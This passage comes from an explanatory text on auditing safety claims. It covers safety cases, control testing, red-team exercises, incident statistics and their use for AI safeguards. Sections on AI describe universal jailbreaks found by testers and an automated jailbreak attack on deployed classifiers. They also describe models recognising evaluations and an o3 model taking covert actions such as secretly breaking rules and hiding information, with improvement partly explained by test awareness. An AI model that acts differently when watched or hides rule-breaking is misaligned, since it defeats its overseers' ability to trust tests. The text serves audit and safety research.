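3. Attach evidence to each smaller claim, such as the defect log, the delivery records and the results of the switch trials.
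4. Look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. The supervisors may not be using the defect log, so 50 may be too low. A tester may leave the lever down.
5. Deal with each defeater. The site can fit a padlock, gather better evidence on the gauge or settle for a weaker claim. Any defeater that remains should stay visible in the case.

The more claims an argument needs, the less likely it is to hold. If a case needs ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. An auditor with limited time should therefore find the weakest essential claim rather than confirm that each claim has a document attached.

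### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, fuel leaking onto a hot pipe started a fire on Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft flying over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people working on it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave wrote that the work became "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise", in a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

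Haddon-Cave (2017) described how this happened in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers. The original manufacturers produced the Nimrod's safety case for several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part, and very few of them knew the case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session while 40% of the risks were still open or poorly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system where fuel could reach the hot pipe.

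The Review concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. That judgement benefits from hindsight, but the 40% figure doesn't depend on it, since anyone at the PowerPoint session could have asked how many risks were still open.

According to Haddon-Cave, audits of military safety cases tended to examine the process rather than the substance. A former railway inspector had made a similar complaint to the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

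Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He wanted the armed forces to keep them, write them in-house with the people who operate the equipment, and make them much shorter. He also proposed calling them "Risk Cases", to remind the writers that they are managing a risk rather than assuming safety.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks that asking people to argue that a system is safe tends to make them look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this confirmation bias among the problems she identified and notes how closely they match Haddon-Cave's. On the System Safety mailing list in 2014, Andrew Rae summarised another of her points, that a regulator reading a safety case may adopt its writers' way of thinking instead of challenging it.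 Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, calls a case free of this bias "extremely difficult, or even impossible" to produce.

Among defenders of safety cases, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write the case at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, answered Rae by asking why the engineers who check civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same bias. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another message on the list, adds that some companies present the same case for the same equipment both in civil aviation and in industries that require safety cases. Its writer saw no systematic bias among assessors who work with them.

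These last two replies are informal opinions and not very strong. They suggest that safety cases may be no worse than other forms of certification, but all of them could still be biased. People are also poor at noticing their own confirmation bias, so an assessor's impression that there is none is weak evidence.

The objection is a good reason to separate the people who write a safety case from those who attack it. Haddon-Cave cites the safety engineer Tim Kelly's warning that organisations too often lack people with the skills to challenge the assumptions. It also helps to write down in advance which result would refute the claim, so that the writers can't later decide that three failures out of 20 were acceptable.

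### From safeguard tests to estimated risk in AI

An AI model may be capable of helping someone do serious harm, so developers increasingly have to argue that its safeguards make it safe. They test those safeguards, but a result such as "the testers found four jailbreaks" doesn't show how much the risk has changed.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to turn a risk into a testable claim. It considers a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice, someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm. The main claim is that, with its safeguards, the assistant does not increase the expected harm beyond a set threshold.

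The developer first asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that represent what such a person would need to know. A red team, people whose job is to get past the safeguards, then tries to obtain answers. The developer records how much time each member spends and how many requests the assistant answers. When the system would have banned a tester, the tester continues the main test and the developer adds time to their total. The developer estimates how much to add from a separate test of how hard it is to get around a ban.

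These times go into a model of the expected annual harm, R:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from each successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are prepared to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for an attacker who spends time t. The integral averages that chance over all attackers.

In the model, safeguards delay the attacker. Suppose an attacker would need 20 days to make all their requests to an unprotected assistant, and getting past the safeguards takes another 40. The attacker then has the same chance of success after 60 days as after 20 days without them. Some attackers will have given up by then, so R is lower.

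The developer calculates R for the protected assistant and subtracts R for a world without the assistant. The difference is the uplift, the extra harm to expect from releasing it. An auditor who wants to know whether the safeguards work needs to compare the protected assistant with the same assistant without safeguards. A very capable assistant may still have an unacceptable uplift with strong safeguards, while a harmless assistant would have almost no uplift even if its safeguards did nothing.

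In the example, the red team keeps working after release, and the developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a jailbreak suddenly appearing that works on any request. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold. The argument wouldn't hold for a harm that an attacker could cause within days, and they leave that problem open.

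In several branches of this safety case, the only evidence listed is "expert assessment". Experts judge, for example, whether the harmful requests are representative and whether the numbers in the model are cautious enough. Clymer and colleagues call the model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally more helpful than having no model.

Murray and colleagues, who work at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, rely on numbers even more heavily. They object that developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, which is only the source of a risk. Their own method has six steps:

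1. Choose scenarios, each with a particular kind of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step of the attack, and the damage.
3. Estimate these numbers for a world with little or no use of AI.
4. Choose an indicator of what AI models can do, such as a benchmark of hacking tasks.
5. Ask experts how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given task.
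6. Combine the answers by simulation, drawing each number at random from the experts' ranges again and again.

The output is a range of possible annual damage, which a regulator or developer could compare with a limit. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to cyberattacks. Nine cybersecurity experts took part in the structured survey on the effect of AI. A single expert reviewed each baseline, and language models supplied further estimates.

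### Do the numbers only dress up guesses?

A long calculation can make nine people's guesses look like a measurement. Language models can supply more estimates, but not necessarily better ones. Murray and colleagues report that their language-model estimator gave answers within 3.6 percentage points of each other when they switched between two similar benchmarks, but this consistency doesn't show that the answers were accurate.

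*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a 2016 NASA review, looked at similar methods for calculating how much confidence a safety argument deserves. It found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. Their proponents usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment or a historical comparison. The example from Clymer and colleagues has the same limitation, though they don't hide it.

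Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, accept that early estimates must rely heavily on experts because AI risks have few precedents. They note that the American nuclear regulator also uses structured expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants. A "low" rating in a register is also somebody's guess, and it is harder to challenge because it doesn't show what that person assumed.

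Numerical predictions can be publicly shown to be wrong. If a model predicts that AI will increase the damage from cyberattacks tenfold and consistently measured annual losses don't change, that counts heavily against the model. One of SaferAI's models predicts a substantial rise in a certain type of ransomware attack once AI systems master a particular benchmark, and security firms should be able to detect a rise that large.

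This approach has little track record so far. In December 2025, the SaferAI researchers still described registering predictions before experiments as future work. They also warned that AI models and attacks are changing at the same time, which makes it hard to attribute a rise in attacks to any one level of AI capability.

An auditor can avoid some of the guesswork by estimating only how much the safeguards reduce the risk. In the formula above, the number of attempts and the damage per success are the same with and without safeguards, so they cancel out when the auditor divides one result by the other. The ratio then depends on how long attackers persist, how their chances improve with time, and how long the safeguards delay them. The first two still need expert judgement, but a red team can measure the delay. If the safeguards also change how many people try, for instance by deterring casual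 attackers, the auditor has to estimate the number of attempts as well.

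## Testing whether controls work

A red team can measure how long an AI developer's safeguards delay an attacker, but red teams never test most controls. Accountants have tested more ordinary controls for decades. They check whether a control would work if people applied it as described (design effectiveness) and whether it did work over a period (operating effectiveness).

Suppose a company wants people who leave to lose access to its systems. Each month a manager compares the list of leavers with the list of live accounts and closes any account that belongs to a leaver. The design is weak because someone who leaves just after a review keeps access for weeks. The control may also work less well than designed if the manager skips months or signs off the review without comparing the lists.

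### What a SOC 2 report covers

Customers of cloud and payroll companies meet this distinction in SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant examines the controls that a service company uses to protect its customers' data. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at one point in time. A Type 2 report also covers their operation, typically over six to 12 months, according to Secure Controls Framework's *What is the difference between SOC 2 Type I and Type II?* Wolf & Company's *SOC Report Testing Expectations for a Type 1 & Type 2 Report* says that the Type 2 auditor samples at random across the period. For example, the auditor might pick some of the employees who left and confirm that the company revoked their access, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

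The period a test covers matters because controls lapse. If nobody closed the accounts of people who left in one month, checking one random leaver from that year would have about a 1 in 12 chance of revealing the lapse. Checking 25 would reveal it about 89% of the time. If the lapse lasted only a week, 25 checks would reveal it less than 40% of the time.

A sample also can't include anyone who is missing from the list it is drawn from. If the list of leavers omits contractors, their accounts could stay open for years while every sampled employee passes. The auditor can guard against this by sampling live accounts as well and asking who owns them.

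Even a careful Type 2 report describes only how the controls performed in an ordinary year. It can support the claim that people who left lost their access, but it doesn't establish whether a thief with a stolen password could get in.

Not all of these reports are careful. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, American accountants worry about software vendors that promise a SOC 2 report within weeks or even hours and pressure audit firms to keep up. One of them, Terry O'Brien, describes firms whose reports are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". The article also warns that a rushed auditor may rely too heavily on the client's word. These accountants have an interest in criticizing the fast providers, who are their competitors, but the claim that the reports are identical is easy to check.

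The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) now tells peer reviewers that when they suspect a problem at an audit firm, they should often pull about five SOC 2 engagements and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). Two companies with different systems should rarely need exactly the same tests. A customer that has the same audit firm's reports on several suppliers can compare them too.

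AiNET, a data-centre company, certified to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that experts from an entity called UpTime Council had inspected its data centre and rated it Tier IV, a standard that requires 99.995% uptime, or at most about 26 minutes of downtime a year. The US government alleged that UpTime Council was not an operating company and had never inspected the site. ETV Bharat's *Indian Origin Ex-CEO Of AiNet Pays USD 1.8 Million To Resolve Case* (2026) reports that AiNET's former chief executive agreed to pay $1.8 million to resolve the case, though a settlement is not a court's finding. A customer can easily check whether an inspector exists and ask what the inspector tested.

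### Ask, watch, read, redo

Auditors have four main ways of testing whether a control operates. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets the standards for audits of American listed companies, ranks them by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From weakest to strongest, they look like this for the monthly review of accounts:

- Ask. The manager says that the review happens every month and explains what it involves.
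- Observe. The auditor watches the manager do one, probably with more care than usual.
- Inspect records. The auditor picks some months and looks for the signed review and the tickets for closing accounts.
- Redo the procedure. The auditor takes the original lists for March, makes the comparison independently and checks whether the manager found the same accounts.

Only repeating the review would catch a manager who signs the form without checking the accounts. If the March form lists no leftover accounts and the auditor finds three, the control failed even though the form is genuine. Under the board's standard, asking about a control is also never enough on its own, and a manager who skips the review can still describe it accurately.

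The ranking holds only if the procedure being repeated is a good test of the control. At Buncefield, an auditor who repeated the routine test of the high-level switch would have recorded a pass, and might have left the lever down too. An auditor should therefore also test the control against the hazard itself, by simulating the actions of a former employee or an attacker, or the movement of a rising lid.

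### How many tests are enough

Suppose a control fails with probability p each time it has to act, and the tests are independent of one another. The chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor who sees no failures can rule out any value of p that would have made such a clean run unlikely, and statisticians usually put the limit for "unlikely" at 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

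When a control passes all n tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/n once n is more than about 20, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So 59 clean tests support a failure rate below 5%, 299 support one below 1%, and 2,995 support one below 0.1%.

Each failure the auditor finds raises the number of tests needed.

| Failures found | Tests needed to support a rate below 5% | Tests needed to support a rate below 1% |
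|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The auditor should choose the number of tests in advance. Otherwise, they may be tempted to dismiss an early failure as a one-off or to keep testing until the figures look good, and both make a bad control more likely to pass.

A sample of 25, a common size in audits of controls that operate every day, leaves room for a failure rate of 11% even if all 25 items pass. That may be acceptable for a routine check with another check behind it, but it gives little assurance about a control that is the last safeguard against a full tank overflowing and forming a vapour cloud.

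These figures also show that passing a test may prove little about a control. The site claimed that the switch on Tank 912 would fail no more than 5% of the time, and three failures in 20 trials would have refuted that claim. A switch that passed all 20 trials could still fail almost 14% of the time. With two failures, which would still have been a pass, the rate could be as high as 28%. The 20 trials could expose a very bad switch, but the site would need 59 trials without a failure to establish its 5% claim, or slightly more than one a week for a year.

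It is easy to write tests that are not independent of one another. Fifty-nine requests to an AI filter that differ only by a word or two are closer to one test than to 59. The tests must also resemble the cases the control will handle, in about the same proportions. If a fifth of an AI assistant's users write in languages that the tests left out, a clean result applies only to the other four-fifths.

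### When someone is trying to get past it

A tank doesn't look for the weak point in its switch. A burglar does, and this undermines the arithmetic.

Suppose an AI filter blocks all but one in 10,000 harmful requests. An auditor who tests it with 299 randomly chosen harmful requests will see no failures about 97% of the time, and can then fairly report a failure rate below 1%. An attacker can instead keep trying, learning from each refusal, until something works, then reuse that wording and share it with others. The same filter may fail close to 100% of the time against those people.

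For this reason, a test against an opponent should measure how much effort the opponent needs to succeed. The same calculation works with hours in place of tests. If a red team works for T hours without success, and successes would occur at a constant average rate, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 3/T per hour. A hundred hours without success would support an average of at least 33 hours per success.

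That figure applies only to attackers with the same skills, tools and access as the red team. Assuming a constant rate also tends to make the defense look stronger than it is, because attackers get better with practice and someone may publish a new technique. A red team may also find nothing because it wasn't very good. An auditor should therefore report who the testers were, how long they had, what they knew and what they tried, and should be wary of a statement that says only that they failed to get in.

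### Breaking into banks with permission

Europe's financial regulators have turned this kind of testing into a formal procedure. The European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a framework for simulated attacks on financial institutions, in 2018. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required the institutions that authorities select to undergo "threat-led penetration testing", normally at least every three years. A test proceeds roughly as follows:

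1. The bank appoints a small control team that knows about the test. The security staff who would have to notice an attack are not told.
2. An outside firm studies who is likely to attack this particular bank, and how. The control team uses its findings to choose at least three scenarios, which the authority has to approve.
3. A red team attacks the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. It tries to reach agreed targets, such as the ability to send a payment.
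4. If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", for instance access to an ordinary employee's account.
5. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders go through the attack together, and the bank writes a plan for fixing what they found.

Secrecy allows the red team to test whether anyone at the bank notices an intruder and how quickly they react, which a written incident response plan can't show. Testing on live systems matters because a test copy may lack the forgotten server or badly configured account through which a real attacker would enter. But a clumsy test on live systems could interrupt the bank's services, so the control team can suspend it.

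Giving the red team a leg-up past the bank's outer defenses lets it test the inner controls even if it can't break in alone. Without that help, strong outer defenses would leave the bank with no evidence of how its inner controls would perform if an attacker got through. The report should distinguish what the red team achieved alone from what it achieved with help.

A test like this can prove that a route into the bank exists, but a few scenarios can't rule out other routes or establish a failure rate. It is also expensive, and a bank's systems change a good deal in three years.

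### Testing the safeguards on an AI model

People also try to defeat AI developers' safeguards, so these need the same testing. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published guidance on evaluating safeguards against misuse. AISI asks developers to state what the safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards they plan to use, gather evidence that these are sufficient, plan how to reassess them after release, and justify the conclusion. The guidance doesn't set a pass mark, and a developer could follow every step while setting itself an easy requirement, so an auditor has to judge the requirement as well as the evidence.

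**Extended access.** A tester with an ordinary account can see that the assistant refused, but not whether the model declined, a classifier blocked the request or the account had been flagged. When AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards and let it test some components with others switched off. OpenAI says AISI sent back more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Switching off one layer, like giving testers a leg-up at a bank, lets them check whether the layer behind it would hold and whether one weakness defeats both.

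According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI's testers had found universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, in every system they tested. Finding one for biological misuse took about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

That is a large improvement, but the evidence covers only two models and one kind of misuse. Seven hours is also less than a working day for a skilled tester, and a jailbreak can spread once someone finds it.

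In February 2026, AISI researchers reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. Estimates of an attacker's effort may therefore become outdated quickly if they count only skilled human hours. The attack triggered many blocks, so the developer has a chance to notice it if someone monitors patterns across requests instead of judging each one alone. An auditor should test this monitoring as well as the filter, for instance by measuring how long a test account that behaves like an attacker's stays open.

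**Rerunning the developer's own tests.** *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders often can't tell the exact conditions under which a developer ran an evaluation, or whether it softened or withheld bad results. An auditor can rerun a random sample of the developer's evaluations.

Because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, the auditor needs to decide beforehand how much difference from the developer's results to accept. Suppose the developer reports that its assistant refuses 95% of a large set of harmful requests, and the auditor reruns 200 of them. Chance alone would usually put the auditor's figure between 92% and 98%. A result of 88% would need an explanation. Perhaps the developer used a stricter version of the filter, counted vague answers as refusals or reported the best of several runs.

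Agreement would show that the developer reported its test accurately, but the test could still be a poor one, like the lever test at Buncefield. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to define their own measures and criteria, and that audits need protection against gaming. As a simple precaution, the auditor can keep some of its requests secret until the test begins. A developer that has seen all the requests in advance can train its filter to block those and little else.

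**Checking that the tested system is the one people use.** An assistant's behaviour depends on its model, its hidden instructions, the tools it can use, the classifier's settings and what happens when the classifier is overloaded. Safeguards may also differ between products or customers. A developer could honestly test one configuration and be running a different one a month later.

The auditor can record the exact version and settings of every part of the system during the test and compare them with what is running after release. They can also send requests through ordinary accounts that the developer doesn't know about, using harmless phrases that the developer has agreed its filter will always block. If 5% of traffic takes a route on which the filter is off, 59 such requests, spread across routes in the same proportions as real traffic, have about a 95% chance of reaching that route at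 least once.

This check needs repeating because an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire automatically when one of them stops being true. They suggest periodic in-depth assessments of slow-moving things such as governance, reviews prompted by new releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of settings that change often. At Buncefield, checking the lever's position after each test would have served the same purpose.

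### Arriving without warning

The evidence that unannounced audits uncover more problems is surprisingly weak, even though they are the obvious remedy for sites that change their behavior when they expect an auditor.

The best test is *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017), which randomly assigned 23 Danish public hospitals to an unannounced inspection (12 hospitals) or an announced one (11 hospitals). All the hospitals expected to be inspected two days before a scheduled meeting with the inspectors. The inspectors visited the announced group on that date and the unannounced group about three months earlier.

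The inspectors used 113 indicators and recorded 16,202 usable measurements. The researchers expected to find shortcomings in about 5% of measurements at hospitals with announced inspections and 10% at hospitals with unannounced ones. They found them in about 3.5% and 4%, respectively. After adjustment, the hospitals with unannounced inspections did 0.6 percentage points worse, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 points worse to 1.3 points better. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the interval excludes the five-point difference the researchers expected.

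A serious limitation is that the hospitals had agreed to take part on the understanding that nobody would publish the results or use them to decide accreditation. Managers who expected a visit therefore had little reason to prepare for it, so the announced visits may have differed little from the unannounced ones. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge this, although they could not confirm rumours that hospitals had deliberately done nothing to prepare.

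The trial's 16,202 measurements also contain less information than their number suggests, because results from the same hospital were much more alike than the researchers had assumed, with a correlation of 0.11 instead of 0.01. By a standard rule of thumb, they are worth about as much as 200 independent measurements. The published interval is narrower than 200 independent measurements would suggest, so it may understate the uncertainty.

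Inspections of Dutch nursing homes gave a similar result. *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* reports that unannounced visits did not reveal more risks or different ones, but gave inspectors a better view of the care. Announced visits were better for assessing the organisation and its preparations for good care, presumably partly because the right people and papers were there. By contrast, Ehlers and colleagues cite an earlier Australian pilot in which more organisations were likely to fail when given short notice.

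An unannounced inspection stops being a surprise once staff recognise the inspector, and evidence from American hospitals suggests that what happens next may matter a good deal. The Joint Commission, which accredits these hospitals, inspects them without giving a date. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined Medicare admissions to 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012, comparing 244,787 admissions during inspection weeks with about 1.46 million in the three weeks before and after.

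Of the patients admitted during an inspection, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the others. The adjusted difference was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). If the inspections caused it, they prevented roughly 290 deaths among these patients, with a range of about 25 to 540 based on the interval. The adjusted difference was larger at major teaching hospitals, at 0.38 points. The researchers also shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, and the real drop was larger than 99.5% of the resulting changes.

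Hospitals could not choose the week, and the patients in both groups were similar, so the comparison is fairly good. But the lower end of the interval is almost zero, and nobody observed what the staff did differently. The researchers found no significant change in infections, deaths from cardiac arrest in hospital or two measures of patient safety. In *Under Scrutiny*, Miller's Harvard Medical School article on the study, they suggest that clinicians may simply have been more alert.

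If that is right, an inspector at one of these hospitals could have recorded the usual indicators accurately and missed the change that mattered, and would also have seen the hospital in one of its better weeks. An auditor who wants to know how a control works in an ordinary week should ask for records from dates the auditor picks before the visit, and compare them with what happens during the visit. Unannounced visits are still useful for checking anything a site can fix in advance, such as a missing padlock, but they mostly waste time when the auditor is assessing a plan.

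### Cars and models that recognise a test

A machine can also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable measuring equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted five to 20 times the limit on most routes. A BMW they also tested mostly stayed within the limit. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using illegal software in about 482,000 cars in the United States.

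Repeating the laboratory test would not have helped, because 299 clean tests would have supported only the true conclusion that the failure rate was below 1% in the laboratory. The researchers made progress by measuring the harm where it occurred.

AI models can also recognise tests, even if nobody designed them to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, scored 0.83, and the human baseline scored 0.92. Newer models may well do better. However, the researchers asked the models directly, so the scores don't measure how often a model considers unprompted whether it is being tested, or acts on its conclusion.

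In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, though they could not say exactly how much.

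Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Of 299 clean tests, only about 60 show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. The auditor can then claim only that the failure rate is below 5%, rather than below 1%. If the model recognises every test, the auditor can claim nothing, as with the Volkswagens.

The 80% is hard to interpret because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Auditors can estimate roughly how often this happens by asking the model afterwards, reading its reasoning if the developer keeps it, and comparing its behaviour in obviously artificial tests with its behaviour in realistic ones. They can also build tests from real tasks and, with protections for users' privacy, examine a sample of what the model did after release.

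## Measuring whether the risk fell

A control can work in tests and in ordinary use without making anyone safer. To find out whether the risk fell, an auditor has to measure the harm, or a close proxy for it, and estimate what would have happened without the control.

### Why a working control may not help

Suppose an AI developer's filter blocks 95% of requests for help with a certain kind of fraud. The filter can affect only the fraud that the assistant would have helped with. If that is 30% of the total, even a perfect filter leaves the other 70%. Some fraudsters whose requests are blocked will use another company's assistant or write their own messages. People may also take more chances once they feel protected. For example, a bank might stop phoning customers to confirm large transfers because its managers have heard that the filters work.

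A simple formula combines these effects. The harm that remains, as a share of the original harm, is

(1 + g) × (1 − s × e × (1 − m))

Here s is the share of the harm that the control could affect, and e is the fraction of that share that it stops. A fraction m of the stopped harm happens anyway by another route, and g is the extra harm from people taking more chances.

If s is 0.3, e is 0.95, m is 0.5 and nobody's behaviour changes, fraud falls by about 14%. If carelessness adds 10% to the remaining fraud, the overall fall is only about 6%. If it adds 20%, fraud rises by about 3%, even though the filter still blocks 95% of requests.

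These numbers are invented, but the same thing could happen with a physical control. Buncefield's supervisors might have filled tanks further past the alarms if they had trusted a reliable switch to stop the flow.

Whether displaced harm matters depends on the claim. A developer could truthfully say that its own assistant now contributes to less fraud, even if some of it has moved elsewhere, but a regulator that wants fewer victims needs to know the total amount of fraud.

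### What a quiet record is worth

Disasters are rare, so a few years without one are weak evidence that the risk fell. If disasters happen independently at a constant average rate of r per year, the chance of having none in t years is e^(−rt). A depot that averages one disaster every ten years has an r of 0.1, so it has an 82% chance of going two years without one even if nothing has improved. If the rate fell to a tenth of that, the chance would be 98%.

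The last column of the table shows how much a record without incidents should change the beliefs of someone who initially thought a tenfold improvement and no improvement were equally likely.

| Years without a disaster | Chance if nothing improved | Chance after a tenfold improvement | Resulting belief in the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 98% | 54% |
| 10 | 37% | 90% | 71% |
| 30 | 5% | 74% | 94% |

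A company with 30 similar depots could collect 30 depot-years of evidence in one year, if no shared cause, such as a design fault, affects them all. One depot would take 30 years to produce as much, and its staff and equipment would change in that time. For the same reason, the Nimrod's 30 years of flying were weak evidence about an ageing aircraft.

A disaster is much stronger evidence about whether the improvement happened than the absence of one. The chance of at least one disaster in two years is 18% without the improvement and 2% with it, so a disaster is about nine times as likely if the improvement never happened. A board is therefore mistaken if it treats a quiet year as proof that the controls work but dismisses a disaster as bad luck.

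### Counting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, such as when a gauge sticks during a delivery but a supervisor notices in time. Near misses happen more often than disasters, so a change in their number is easier to detect.

Suppose a depot records 10 near misses in the year before a new control and five in the year after. If the control did nothing, each of the 15 was equally likely to happen in either year. The second year would then have five or fewer about 15% of the time, so the fall could easily be chance. If the count fell from 40 to 20, the same calculation would give about 0.7%. Both falls are 50%, but only the larger counts give much reason to think something changed.

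This calculation assumes that near misses are independent and that the depot was equally busy in both years. One unrepaired fault can produce a dozen near misses in a month, so the counts vary more than the calculation assumes. If the depot handled half as many deliveries in the second year and had half as many near misses, the rate of near misses per delivery would be unchanged.

Auditors also tend to arrive after a bad year. If 100 identical depots average four near misses a year, about five of them will have eight or more in a given year by chance. If head office sends auditors to those five, the depots will probably average about four the following year, even if the audits change nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it can make a useless audit appear to have halved the number of near misses.

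Reporting habits cause more trouble, because a near-miss count depends on people's willingness to report as well as on what happened.

| Situation | Actual near misses | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new control | 40 | 25% | 10 |
| Control works and managers encourage reports | 20 | 75% | 15 |
| Control does nothing and managers' bonuses depend on a low count | 40 | 12.5% | 5 |

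Reported incidents can fall because staff report fewer of them, so an auditor who looks only at the number of reports could reward the wrong managers. The auditor can compare the reports with records that nobody has to volunteer, such as automatic gauge readings or repair invoices. It also helps to check which kinds of reports fell. People can leave out a minor scare more easily than an injury that needs an ambulance, so if only reports of minor events fell, staff may have stopped reporting them.

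### Choosing a leading indicator

A leading indicator is a measure that should change before the harm does. Safety managers often use the number of inspections completed or the share of staff trained, because these are easy to collect. But these measures show how much safety work people did, and the link between that work and the harm is often only an assumption.

That assumption is explicit in Safe Work Australia's *Health and Safety Management Systems*, a study of 20 Australian workplaces from the mid-1990s. The researchers doubted that injury data were reliable, so they rated each workplace on features such as senior managers' involvement and the control of hazards at source. They judged two systems highly developed, six developed and 12 under-developed. The ratings may well be right, but they can't show that the two top-rated workplaces had less risk, because the researchers chose features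 they assumed would reduce injuries. An earlier survey in the same project found fewer compensation claims at workplaces with developed systems, but safer firms may have more time to develop them.

A good leading indicator has most of these properties:

- It measures a step on the way to the harm, as a count of stuck gauges does for overflows.
- It happens often enough for a real change to stand out from chance.
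- The people it judges can't improve it without reducing the risk. They can raise a training rate by shortening the course.
- Someone can count it without relying on those people's reports.
- It has predicted the harm before, at this site or at others like it.

For an AI developer, the number of safety reviews would fail most of these tests. The share of dangerous answers in a random sample of real conversations would do better, as would the number of unauthorised connections out of a test environment.

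### Random inspections and injuries

The most convincing way to measure a safety practice's effect is to compare places that have it with similar places that don't, but researchers rarely do this. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad, 2020) criticizes the field for producing many tools and case studies but little evidence about what works. One example is the safety case. Regulators and engineers in almost every safety-critical industry rely on safety cases or an equivalent, but there is little or no research on whether they make systems safer.

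The evidence on government workplace inspections is better because some agencies choose sites at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not inspected. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. The published confidence intervals appear to be on a logarithmic scale. Converted to percentages, they are about 2% to 16% for injuries and about 8% to 40% for costs. There was no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

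The study, sometimes described as a randomised trial, is only partly one. The US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review with the same title as the study, explains that the researchers did not know which firms had been in the draw but not selected, so they had to build a comparison group by matching firms on characteristics such as industry and region. The department therefore rated the causal evidence as moderate. Injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes it less likely that the matching produced the result.

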